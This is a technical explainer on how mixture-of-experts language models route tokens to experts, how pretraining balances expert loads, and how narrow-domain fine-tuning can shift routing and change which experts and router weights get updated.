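# Routing Drift and Load Imbalance When Mixture-of-Experts Models Are Fine-Tuned on Narrow Data

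## How a mixture-of-experts layer assigns tokens, and how pretraining balances them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned router that picks only a few of them to run on each token (a word or a fragment of one). This lets a developer add parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without adding much computation. Most of the leading open language models of 2026 use this design (Hernanz, 2026, *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*).

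Developers first pretrain a mixture-of-experts model on a huge and varied body of text, up to trillions of tokens, while taking steps to spread tokens about equally among the experts. They, or somebody who has downloaded the model, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, often from one field such as law, medicine or code. Fine-tuning starts from the routing that pretraining produced, and much of what happens later depends on how the developers balanced the experts.

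### One token through one layer

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a convenient example, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data, code and logs. The model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token.

OLMoE, like other transformer language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. OLMoE replaces the single large feed-forward network in each layer with 64 small ones, called experts, and runs eight of them for each token.

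Suppose the word "integral" in a physics paper reaches such a layer as a vector $x$, a list of numbers that stands for the word in its context. The router is a matrix with one row per expert, so multiplying it by $x$ gives 64 raw scores, $z_1$ to $z_{64}$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{64} e^{z_j}}$$

They are all positive and add up to 1. Top-k selection, here with $k = 8$, keeps the eight experts with the highest $p_i$ and skips the other 56 altogether. Each of the eight computes its output $E_i(x)$. The layer multiplies that output by the expert's gate weight, which in OLMoE is simply $p_i$, and adds up the results:

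$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-8}} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

The layer then adds $y$ to its input vector and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 64 experts. Each router can choose eight of 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways, and the number of possible routes through the stack multiplies by that figure at each layer.

The softmax runs over all 64 experts, so the gate weights of the eight selected experts add up to less than 1. If the router gave every expert the same score, each weight would be 1/64 and the eight would total 0.125. The total is larger when the router scores a few experts well above the rest. Training can therefore change how the layer processes a token by replacing some of the eight experts, or by keeping the same eight and scaling their outputs up or down.

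The other common scoring uses the sigmoid function, $s_i = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$, which squeezes each raw score into the range from 0 to 1 on its own. Under softmax, a higher score for one expert lowers the probabilities of all the rest. Sigmoid scores don't compete in this way, and they don't add up to anything in particular, so the layer usually divides each selected score by the sum of the selected scores. Hernanz writes out the version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made popular, with $S$ for the set of selected experts:

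$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}\, E_i(x)$$

The first term is a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router selects. It is meant to learn common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialize, but the evidence for this is thin. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced one routed expert with a shared one and got slightly worse results, which they attributed to losing almost 90% of the possible expert combinations. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 pretraining runs on models of up to 6.6 billion parameters and found that a shared expert left quality the same or lowered it. Some developers still use shared experts, which then process every token in any later fine-tune.

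### Why the router collapses

These formulas don't make the router spread tokens across the experts, and without a balancing mechanism it doesn't. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) gave the explanation that later work still repeats. Early in training, some experts happen to receive a few more tokens than others. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so those experts improve faster. The router, which trains at the same time to reduce the same prediction error, then gives them higher scores, and they receive still more tokens. The experts that receive few tokens hardly train, so their scores stay low and the router rarely chooses them.

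They trained language models with 256 experts and four selections per token, some with balancing terms in the training loss and one without. In the model without them, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all tokens. With two small balancing terms, it received 1.14 times the average. Test perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 39.8 without balancing and 35.6 or 35.7 with it, almost regardless of which terms they used or how strongly they weighted them. These results may not hold at other scales or on text other than news sentences.

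*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the same self-perpetuating cycle in current models. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the problem to two experts, a softmax router and positive feedback, which are enough to produce an abrupt jump to lopsided load. They also produce hysteresis, meaning that the load stays lopsided when conditions return to what they were before the jump. The model leaves out the data, the top-k step and the experts' own parameters, so it shows that feedback is sufficient for collapse but can't show that feedback is the only cause in a real training run.

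### The load-balancing loss

The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. For a layer with $N$ experts it is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the load of expert $i$, the share of expert selections in a batch of text that go to it, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives expert $i$ over the same batch. At perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, so each product is $1/N^2$, the $N$ products sum to $1/N$, and the factor of $N$ in front makes the penalty 1. If the selections and the probability are each split evenly among only eight of 64 experts, each of those experts' products is $1/64$, the sum is $1/8$, and the penalty is 8.

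The penalty multiplies two quantities that measure nearly the same thing because only one of them has a gradient (the slope that tells training which way to adjust a parameter). The load $f_i$ is a count and has no gradient, but the average probability $P_i$ does, as *MoELoRA* (2024) explains. Training therefore treats $f_i$ as a fixed number, and the gradient of the penalty with respect to $P_i$ is $N f_i$, so the penalty pushes harder to lower the probability of a busier expert. When all loads are equal, the pushes are equal too, and they cancel because the probabilities must add up to 1.

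If the average probabilities are all $1/N$, the penalty equals 1 whatever the loads are, because the $f_i$ always sum to 1. Balance also gives a penalty of 1, so that value doesn't guarantee balance. Some implementations define $f_i$ as the share of tokens that reach expert $i$. Since each token reaches $k$ experts, those shares sum to $k$, and the balanced value becomes $k$ instead of 1.

Developers multiply the penalty by a small weight, usually called $\alpha$, and add it to the ordinary prediction loss. In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training one model with it, using $\alpha = 0.01$, and one without. The model with the penalty predicted both training and held-out text better after only a few billion tokens. In the other model, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some tokens, but the rest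 stayed nearly idle while still taking up memory.

They kept the penalty, but worried that forcing the model to use all experts about equally might prevent experts from specializing in particular kinds of text. They suspected that this was why earlier studies had found so little specialization, and they called removing the penalty an important direction for research. Another objection is that the penalty's gradient is unrelated to predicting text and sometimes works against it. This is a more serious problem when the text is narrow and the best routing for it is uneven.

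### Balancing by a bias instead

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a method with no penalty at all. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$, but it computes the gate weights from $s_i$ alone, so the bias affects who runs and has no effect on how loudly. After every training step the method counts how many tokens each expert received, $c_i$, compares that with the average $\bar{c}$, and updates

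$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

with $u = 0.001$. An overloaded expert becomes slightly harder to select and an underloaded one slightly easier, by the same fixed amount however large the imbalance. The bias receives no gradient. It is a small thermostat attached to the router, and it is slow. If the router scores one expert 0.1 above another for every token, the two receive equal loads only once the first one's bias has fallen about 0.1 below the second's. Both biases start at zero, and the gap between them can widen by at most 0.002 per step, so getting there takes about 50 steps or more.

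Wang and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a three-billion-parameter model on 200 billion. They used sigmoid scoring instead of softmax because it did better in their baseline. In the smaller model, the busiest expert exceeded its fair share of tokens by 72% with the conventional loss and by 4% with the bias. In the larger model, the figures were 52% and 4%. Perplexity was also lower with the bias, by less than 1% (9.50 against 9.56 in the smaller model and 7.92 against 7.97 in the larger). A tenfold smaller $u$ corrected imbalances too slowly early in training, and a tenfold larger one made the biases fluctuate later.

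Both methods are in use today, often together. In Hernanz's survey of recent open models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 combine the bias with a balancing loss, MiMo-V2.6 uses the bias, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only the loss. The choice seems to have little effect on the pretrained model's quality. Li and colleagues compared four combinations of loss weight and bias rate and found them about equally good for layers of up to 512 experts, except when both were at their stronger setting. The choice does matter for fine-tuning, because a model trained with the bias stores a number for each expert that still affects which experts run.

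### Balanced over which tokens?

Both formulas average over a batch, and the choice of batch turned out to be the most important decision. Large training runs split each step's data, called the global batch, across many processors. The global batch often contains hundreds or thousands of text sequences, while the portion on one processor, called a micro-batch, may contain one or two. To control the mix of data, developers commonly fill a micro-batch with text from a single source, such as code or Chinese literature. Most open training frameworks computed the balancing loss inside each micro-batch and then averaged the results.

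Suppose a layer has 64 experts and a global batch is half code and half mathematics, in separate micro-batches. Suppose also that the router has learned to send code only to the first 32 experts and mathematics only to the other 32, spread evenly within each group. Over the global batch, every expert has load and average probability 1/64, so the penalty is at its balanced value of 1. Within the code micro-batch, 32 experts have load and average probability 1/32 and the others have zero, so the penalty is $64 \times 32 \times (1/32)^2 = 2$. The mathematics micro-batch also gives 2. Although the routing is the same in both cases, computing the penalty within each micro-batch penalizes the specialization that the design is supposed to encourage.

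Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested this at scale. The group, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, added a communication step that shares the counts $f_i$ across processors before each one computes its loss. Where there were too few processors to cover a global batch, they accumulated counts over successive small batches. They trained models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion total parameters on 120 or 400 billion tokens, and compared them on perplexity and on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics:

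| Model (total parameters) | Sequences balanced over | Average perplexity | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 120B tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| 3.4B, 120B tokens | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 15B, 400B tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15B, 400B tokens | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43B, 120B tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43B, 120B tokens | 128 | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

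Counting over the global batch gave better results than counting over a micro-batch in every pair. This could have been because a count over more tokens is less noisy. A control experiment tested this by balancing over a random sample of the global batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds. This sample did almost as well as the full global batch (perplexity 8.041 against 8.038, with 8.167 for the ordinary micro-batch). The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens.

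The experts also came to specialize by subject. With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in the code and mathematics test sets, whereas with global balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. General, legal and literary texts in Chinese tended to share the same heavily used experts, which were almost entirely different from those for code.

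Qiu and colleagues also changed the balancing scope partway through a run of 100,000 steps on the 3.4-billion-parameter model. Balancing over two sequences throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 throughout gave 7.199. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps recovered only about half of the difference, and later switches recovered less. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the router settling early, which Muennighoff and colleagues had measured in OLMoE: after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of a token's eight experts were already the ones it would have at the end. A model that balanced over 512 sequences for the first half of training and over two for the second half ended at 7.373, nearly as bad as if it had never used the wider scope. These are pretraining results, and Qiu and colleagues say they did not study fine-tuning. But when a model is fine-tuned on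 one domain with the balancing loss left on, the loss uses counts from that domain alone, however large the batch.

Global counting slows training because processors whose experts are busy at a given moment hold up the others. The largest model ran 5.8% slower per step. Adding back a micro-batch penalty at a hundredth of the weight cut the slowdown to 2.6% with little loss of quality.

Perplexity measures specialization only indirectly, because on ordinary training text nobody knows which expert should receive which token. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built a setting where this is known. They trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia articles in eight languages that mostly use different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew, Hindi and Korean. Their small model had one MoE layer with 32 experts and selected four per token, so each language could have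 exactly four experts of its own. For comparison, they built a reference router that enforces this assignment for about half the tokens, and it beat every learned router they tried. Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, and a version that forced every token onto its language's experts did worse than routers that learned freely.

They then trained 98 configurations, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences it balanced over (from one to 64). For each configuration they recorded purity and utilization. Purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. Utilization reaches its maximum of 1 when all loads are equal. When the methods balanced over a single sequence, the tradeoff between purity and utilization was nearly linear. With more sequences the tradeoff weakened, and the best configurations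 scored high on both. Four very different balancing methods, including the loss and the bias, gave similar results when they balanced over the same number of sequences.

That last finding affects how to read the original comparison between the bias and the loss. Qiu and colleagues noted that Wang and colleagues didn't make clear over which tokens they counted loads. When Qiu and colleagues tested both methods at the same scope, the loss did slightly better (8.038 against 8.080 over 512 sequences). Part of the bias's early advantage may therefore have come from a difference in scope.

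Languages with separate scripts are much more distinct domains than contract law and tax law, and a one-layer model is a toy, so Falke and colleagues repeated the scope comparison on a 9.6-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. Utilization was about 0.96 whether they balanced over 4, 16 or 64 sequences, but held-out loss improved with each increase. The gains were largest on scientific papers and mathematics and smaller on general web text. They also point out that developers balance for two different reasons and tend to conflate them. Preventing collapse requires only that every expert gets a useful amount of training over the whole run, while keeping all processors busy requires nearly equal loads in every micro-batch. Frameworks moved towards the strict version mostly for this second reason.

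### What a fine-tune starts from

A pretrained router is thus balanced over its training mixture as a whole, but its loads can be quite uneven within any one part of that mixture. Muennighoff and colleagues show this for OLMoE, where even routing would send 12.5% of tokens to each of the 64 experts. On general web pages, the loads stay reasonably close to that share. On arXiv papers, one expert in the first layer processes nearly every token, and in other layers some experts process far more than 12.5% of tokens and others far less.

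Their balancing loss also varies by kind of text. After pretraining it was 9.09 on web pages, 13.85 on GitHub code and 14.48 on Wikipedia. Each token goes to eight of 64 experts, so the loss could not exceed 8 if it measured each expert's load as a share of selections. It presumably measures load as a share of tokens instead, which makes 8 the balanced value. If so, the loss is about 14% above balance on web pages, 73% on code and 81% on Wikipedia.

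How unevenly a model uses its experts depends on its history. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the same measurement on Mixtral, an MoE model with eight experts per layer, and found every expert close to its even share in every domain. They suspect that its developers started from an ordinary model and copied its feed-forward network into all eight experts. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the general lack of specialization in MoE models to micro-batch balancing. Both explanations could be true. Balancing can also fail in individual layers. The developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra used both the bias and the loss, but Hernanz reports that by 12 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer received about 12 times its fair share, compared with roughly 1.2 times in the median layer.

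A developer who fine-tunes on contracts or radiology reports starts with a router of this kind and gives it text from only a narrow part of the range it was balanced over. This raises the questions of whether the router still sends tokens to the same experts after training, and whether the experts that the narrow data seldom uses keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

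## Theory: which weights a narrow fine-tune changes

Fine-tuning all the weights of a mixture-of-experts model still trains some of them on far more tokens than others. Attention layers, routers and shared experts process every token, but a routed expert learns directly only from the tokens that the router sends to it.

### The gradient of one expert

Write $\theta_i$ for the weights of expert $i$, $\ell$ for the loss, $x$ for the hidden state (the vector that reaches the layer for one token) and $S(x)$ for the set of experts that the router selects for it. If expert $i$ is outside that set, its output never enters the layer's sum $y$. Changing $\theta_i$ slightly then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient from that token is exactly zero. If expert $i$ is in the set, the chain rule gives

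$$Z_i(x) = g_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gate weight. Averaging over all tokens, including those that contribute zero, gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = p_i \; \mathbb{E}\big[Z_i(x) \mid i \in S(x)\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, use this derivation to argue that ordinary fine-tuning starves rarely selected experts. An expert that receives a hundredth of its even share has a gradient 100 times smaller than it would under even routing, provided its average gradient when selected is the same.

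That condition can fail in either direction. A rarely selected expert may receive unusual tokens that the model predicts badly, and each of these produces a larger gradient. The gate weight is also part of $Z_i$, so an expert usually ranked last of the eight selected gets a weaker gradient than one usually ranked first, even if both process the same number of tokens.

He and colleagues also estimate that the expert receives about $Tp_i$ updates over $T$ steps of one token each. They describe rare selection as a bottleneck in both the size of the gradient and the number of updates, but these are the same factor of $p_i$. The average gradient is small because most tokens contribute nothing to it, so multiplying the two effects would wrongly give $p_i^2$.

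Real training steps also average over a batch, so $Tp_i$, which counts tokens, is a poor guide to how many steps update the expert. In a batch of 4,000 tokens, an expert with $p_i = 0.001$ receives four on average. If selections were independent, only about 2% of batches would send it none, so it would change at almost every step.

He and colleagues compared gradient sizes for routed experts and for a few experts that their method always selects. The routed experts had smaller gradients throughout training, as the derivation predicts. But the measurement averages over all the routed experts, so it doesn't show whether each expert's gradient size is proportional to $p_i$.

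The factor matters especially when a fine-tune mixes two kinds of data. Unlearning is the clearest case: training raises the loss on text the model should forget while holding it down on other text, the retain data. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, derived the gradient of one expert under such an objective:

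$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = -\,p_i^{f}\,\bar g_i^{f} + \lambda\, p_i^{r}\,\bar g_i^{r}$$

Here $f$ marks the forget data, $r$ marks the retain data, each $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the tokens of one kind that reach the expert, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retain loss. Suppose 30% of forget tokens and 1% of retain tokens select an expert. With $\lambda = 1$ and average gradients of equal size, the forget term is 30 times as large as the retain term. Raising $\lambda$ to 30 makes the two terms equal for this expert, but for another expert that 10% of both kinds select, the retain term would then be 30 times as large as the forget term.

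The same arithmetic applies when a developer adds general text to a narrow fine-tune to preserve the model's old behaviour. The general text protects an expert only to the extent that the router sends its tokens to that expert.

### Never selected and rarely selected

A fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 10 million tokens. An expert that the router selects for 0.1% of them processes 10,000 tokens in one pass through the data. That is 125 times fewer than its even share in an OLMoE-like layer (12.5% of tokens), so the expert would look idle on a usage chart. But 10,000 tokens is as much text as 20 examples, which is enough to change how the expert processes the kinds of token it receives.

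An expert with $p_i = 0$ has a gradient of exactly zero, but a sample can't easily establish that $p_i$ is zero. If the router never selects the expert in a sample of 100,000 tokens, $p_i$ could still be as high as about 0.00003 (the usual 95% limit, three divided by the sample size). That would mean up to 300 selections over the full 10 million tokens. The router may also start selecting the expert partway through training.

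Narrow text is also more varied than its subject suggests, because legal and medical text contains digits, punctuation and names, as other text does. An expert that handles only the formatting marker at the start of each example would process 20,000 tokens here, whatever the domain.

He and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sum of random trials is to fall far below its mean, to argue that the number of updates stays close to $Tp_i$. For an expected 10,000 selections, the bound puts the probability of 9,000 or fewer below $e^{-50}$. The bound assumes independent trials, and they concede that routing isn't strictly independent. If the router sent all or none of each example's tokens to the expert, there would be only 20,000 trials with 20 expected successes, and the bound for the same 10% shortfall would be 0.90, which guarantees almost nothing. An expert's exposure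 can therefore depend on whether the data includes a few unusual documents.

### What Adam does to a small gradient

The derivation describes the gradient. How far the weights move depends on the optimizer, and most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and after a correction early in training it changes the weight by

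$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by that constant, and the constant cancels. Suppose a weight in a busy expert has a steady gradient of $10^{-3}$ and its counterpart in a rarely selected expert has $10^{-6}$. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 1,000 times as far. Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per step.

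Gradient noise brings back part of the attenuation. Hernanz points out that an expert with a low load sums its gradient over few tokens, so the gradient fluctuates more relative to its mean, and Adam divides by a quantity that includes these fluctuations. If the expert receives $n$ tokens per batch, the steady part of its gradient grows with $n$ and the noise with $\sqrt{n}$. When noise dominates, the consistent part of Adam's movement therefore grows with $\sqrt{n}$. An expert that receives 1/125 of its even share of tokens would drift about 1/11 as far in any consistent direction under Adam, and 1/125 as far under plain gradient descent. The noise also moves the weights in no particular direction, by about as much in a rarely selected expert as in a busy one.

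The same square root appears when an expert receives no tokens for whole steps. Suppose its gradient has a fixed size once every 100 steps and is zero in between. With Adam's usual settings (0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second), each nonzero gradient moves a weight by about $10\eta$ in total as the momentum decays. An expert with the same gradient at every step would move $100\eta$ over those 100 steps. Making the gradient 100 times less frequent therefore reduces the movement only by a factor of 10.

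In small pretraining runs, Hernanz measured the correlation, across the experts of a layer, between the number of tokens an expert received in a step and how much its weights changed. The correlation was 0.38 under AdamW and 0.02 under Muon, a newer optimizer that gives each weight matrix an update of about the same size whatever its gradient. A balancing bias kept the loads fairly even in those runs, so they can't show how much an expert's weights would change if it received a hundredth of an even share of the tokens.

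Adam stops compensating for small gradients once they fall to the scale of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves a weight by $0.99\eta$ per step, one of $10^{-8}$ by $0.5\eta$, and one of $10^{-9}$ by $0.09\eta$. Well below $\epsilon$, the step is nearly proportional to the gradient, so $p_i$ has its full effect.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found this regime in a 60-billion-parameter model they pretrained with 768 routed experts per layer. The gradients of experts in the lower layers were so small that $\epsilon$ suppressed their updates, while weight decay kept shrinking their weights, eventually to less than a tenth of their initial size. The training loss and the usual balance measurements looked normal throughout. Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ or switching to Muon kept the weights large, but downstream performance did not improve accordingly.

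It is safe to infer that an expert the router rarely selects will barely change under plain gradient descent, or when its gradients are below $\epsilon$. Many experts in an ordinary fine-tune probably fall between these cases, where the same inference can overstate their protection by a factor of ten or more.

### Weight decay and leftover momentum

Two parts of the optimizer can change an expert's weights without any tokens reaching it. AdamW's weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ now stands for the decay setting. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the result is

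$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{1000} \approx 0.9999$$

a shrinkage of 0.01%, too small to matter for almost any purpose. The effect grows with the product of the three numbers. A longer and hotter fine-tune, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, would shrink an idle expert by almost 10%. Jin and colleagues used a decay of 0.1 over 90,000 steps, which is one reason their experts could collapse.

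The same fine-tune can slightly shrink an idle expert in one framework and leave it unchanged in another, depending on whether the software applies weight decay to it. In PyTorch, a widely used training library, an optimizer skips a parameter that has no gradient but takes a normal step, including weight decay, when the gradient is zero. By default PyTorch clears gradients to "none" after each step, so an expert that no token selected may stay bit-for-bit identical. But the gradient is zero instead if the code calls every expert, passing an empty list of tokens to the idle ones, or if the framework stores all gradients in one preallocated block of memory. Jin and colleagues list the way the Megatron framework handles its gradient buffer among the things that alter how experts learn.

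Momentum can also move an expert's weights after its tokens stop. If the gradient had been steady, Adam's running average shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and each weight moves by about $9\eta$ more in total. If the software instead skips parameters that have no gradient, the leftover momentum is stored and takes effect when the expert next receives a token. An expert that has never received a token has no momentum, unless the developer resumes from saved optimizer state.

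LoRA fine-tuning avoids both effects for unselected experts. It freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trainable matrices, one of which starts at zero. If no token reaches an expert, that matrix stays at zero, so the product is also zero even if weight decay changes the other matrix.

### Which router rows receive gradient

An expert's row in the router can change while the expert itself receives nothing. Whether it does depends on how the layer computes gate weights. Let $a_i = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\cdot E_i(x)$, the rate at which the loss rises as expert $i$'s gate weight increases. For a softmax over all experts, with the probabilities (here $q_i$, to avoid confusion with $p_i$) used directly as gate weights, the gradient for the raw score $z_j$ of an unselected expert is

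$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = -\,q_j \sum_{i \in S(x)} q_i\, a_i$$

This gradient isn't zero, because raising $z_j$ takes probability away from the selected experts. Suppose the selected experts have a total probability of 0.6 and each has $a_i = -1$, so more weight on any of them would lower the loss. An unselected expert with $q_j = 0.01$ then has a gradient of $+0.006$, and training lowers its score. A selected expert with probability 0.1 has a gradient of $0.1 \times (-1 + 0.6) = -0.04$, and training raises its score. If more weight on the selected experts would raise the loss, both gradients change sign.

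Even if the router never selects an expert, that expert's row in the router's weight matrix can therefore train on all 10 million tokens. These updates don't depend on what the expert would have contributed, because the model never computes its output. They also affect text outside the fine-tuning domain. Lowering the expert's score on a contract's hidden state subtracts a multiple of that vector from the row, which lowers the score on any other text whose hidden states point partly in the same direction.

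If the layer divides the selected gate weights by their sum, the unselected router rows receive no gradient unless there is a balancing loss. This is because a softmax renormalized in this way depends only on the scores of the selected experts. The same is true of the sigmoid version that Hernanz uses with the same division. The selected weights then always add up to 1, so training can raise one only by lowering others.

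| How the layer computes gate weights | Losses in use | Row of an unselected expert |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all experts, used as is | Prediction loss | Gradient from every token |
| Softmax or sigmoid, divided by the sum over selected experts | Prediction loss | No gradient |
| Any of these | Prediction loss and balancing loss | Gradient from every token |

The last line holds because the balancing loss uses each expert's average probability, computed over all experts. Its gradient therefore raises an idle expert's score on tokens that do not select that expert. If a developer leaves the loss on during a narrow fine-tune, an idle expert may start to receive tokens from contracts or radiology reports and train on them.

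DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method that He and colleagues use for comparison, deliberately passes gradient to every row. It runs all the experts and, in the backward pass, treats top-k selection as if it had selected all of them. The gradient for an unselected row then depends on what that expert would have contributed. He and colleagues object that these gradients are biased because they correspond to a computation the model didn't perform.

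The balancing bias can also change an expert's role. If a developer leaves the bias updates running, an idle expert's bias can rise by 1 relative to an overloaded expert's in 500 steps, well within the length of an ordinary fine-tune. Sigmoid scores differ by at most 1, so, as Hernanz notes, a bias gap of that size ranks one expert above the other for every token, regardless of the router's scores. The updates would normally reverse once the loads evened out, but on narrow text the idle expert would by then be receiving a full share of the domain's tokens.

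### The same expert with a different input

Fine-tuning can change the routing even if a developer freezes the router and all the experts. Each router's input is a hidden state that the earlier layers produce, so changing the attention in those layers changes that input.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $x = (2.00,\ 0.98)$. The eighth-ranked expert has the router row $(1.0,\ 0.2)$ and the ninth-ranked has $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. Their raw scores are

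$$2.00 \times 1.0 + 0.98 \times 0.2 = 2.196 \qquad 2.00 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.6 = 2.188$$

so the first of the two takes the last of the eight places. Fine-tuning then shifts the hidden state to $(1.99,\ 1.00)$, a move of about 1% of its length. The scores become 2.190 and 2.192, and the other expert takes the place.

Such near-ties are common. If 64 raw scores were drawn from a bell curve, the eighth and ninth highest would on average be only about 0.07 standard deviations apart. Most of these swaps are individually small, because the last expert selected usually has the smallest gate weight. If the eight weights add up to 0.4 and the eighth is 0.02, the swap replaces a twentieth of the mixture but lowers top-k overlap from 100% to 87.5%, so overlap alone doesn't measure how much the output changed. The altered output then enters the next layer, whose router may have near-ties of its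 own.

Hernanz's pretraining runs give some evidence that routing depends heavily on what comes before the router. He measured how far apart the balancing biases had to move to keep the loads even. When AdamW trained the rest of the network, this gap in the first MoE layer was 0.099 with a router trained by Muon and 0.095 with one trained by AdamW. When Muon trained the rest of the network, the gaps were 0.198 and 0.175, so the router's own optimizer made little difference.

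Hernanz traced the early overload to a direction that all the hidden states shared. Let $c$ be the average hidden state in a batch and $w_i$ the router row of expert $i$. The raw score splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot c + w_i \cdot (x - c)$$

The first part is the same for every token, so a large $c$ makes all tokens prefer the same experts. In Hernanz's runs with Muon, the busiest expert of the first MoE layer received on average 3.3 to 4.7 times its fair share early in training. Subtracting $c$ only from the router's input reduced this to 1.11 to 1.16 times and changed the loss by about 0.001. This intervention supports a causal claim, but the models had about 55 million active parameters and the runs covered only 3,000 steps of pretraining.

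Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick reach a similar view in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* by studying routers at random initialization, before any balancing loss has had an effect. A random router spreads tokens across the experts when the hidden states are diverse, but concentrates them on a few when the hidden states collapse towards one another.

Neither study fine-tunes a model, but the same mechanism should apply to fine-tuning. Text from one field probably produces hidden states that are more alike than those from a broad mixture. If training on that text adds a common component to every hidden state, the router's preferences shift together for all tokens, including those from other fields. The unlearning method of Xie and colleagues can also shift routing. It updates only the experts that the router selects unusually often for the forget data, but changing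 an expert in layer 5 changes the input to the router in layer 6.

### Concentration that feeds itself

The feedback loop that makes an unbalanced router collapse in pretraining may also run during a fine-tune. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* writes this loop as an equation for two experts. At each step a softmax with temperature $T$ picks one of them. The score of the chosen expert rises in proportion to a reinforcement strength $a$, both scores decay at a rate $\gamma$, and a constant $h$ represents data that favour one expert over the other. In the limit of small steps, the difference $d$ between the two scores follows

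$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = a \tanh\!\left(\frac{d}{2T}\right) - \gamma d + h$$

The hyperbolic tangent here equals the difference between the two experts' loads. The first term widens the gap between the scores and the second narrows it.

If $h = 0$ and $a$ is below $2\gamma T$, the scores always return to balance. Above that threshold, balance is unstable and the system settles on one expert or the other. With $\gamma = T = 1$, the threshold is 2. The loads settle at about 75% and 25% when $a = 2.2$, and at 93% and 7% when $a = 3$. Small changes in feedback strength can thus have large effects on the load.

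The equation also gives the size of the hysteresis. At $a = 3$, once skewed data have pushed the system towards the first expert, it flips only if the data come to favour the second expert by more than $h = 0.42$. If a real model behaved this way, adding some general text after a narrow fine-tune might not restore the old routing.

A balancing term with strength $\rho$ replaces $a$ by $a - \rho$. With $a = 3$ and $\rho = 1.2$, the effective strength is 1.8 and the loads return to balance. Removing the term raises it back to 3, and the loads become unbalanced. This suggests why switching off the balancing loss might start a collapse, but $a$ and $\rho$ are free parameters, and nobody has estimated them for a fine-tune.

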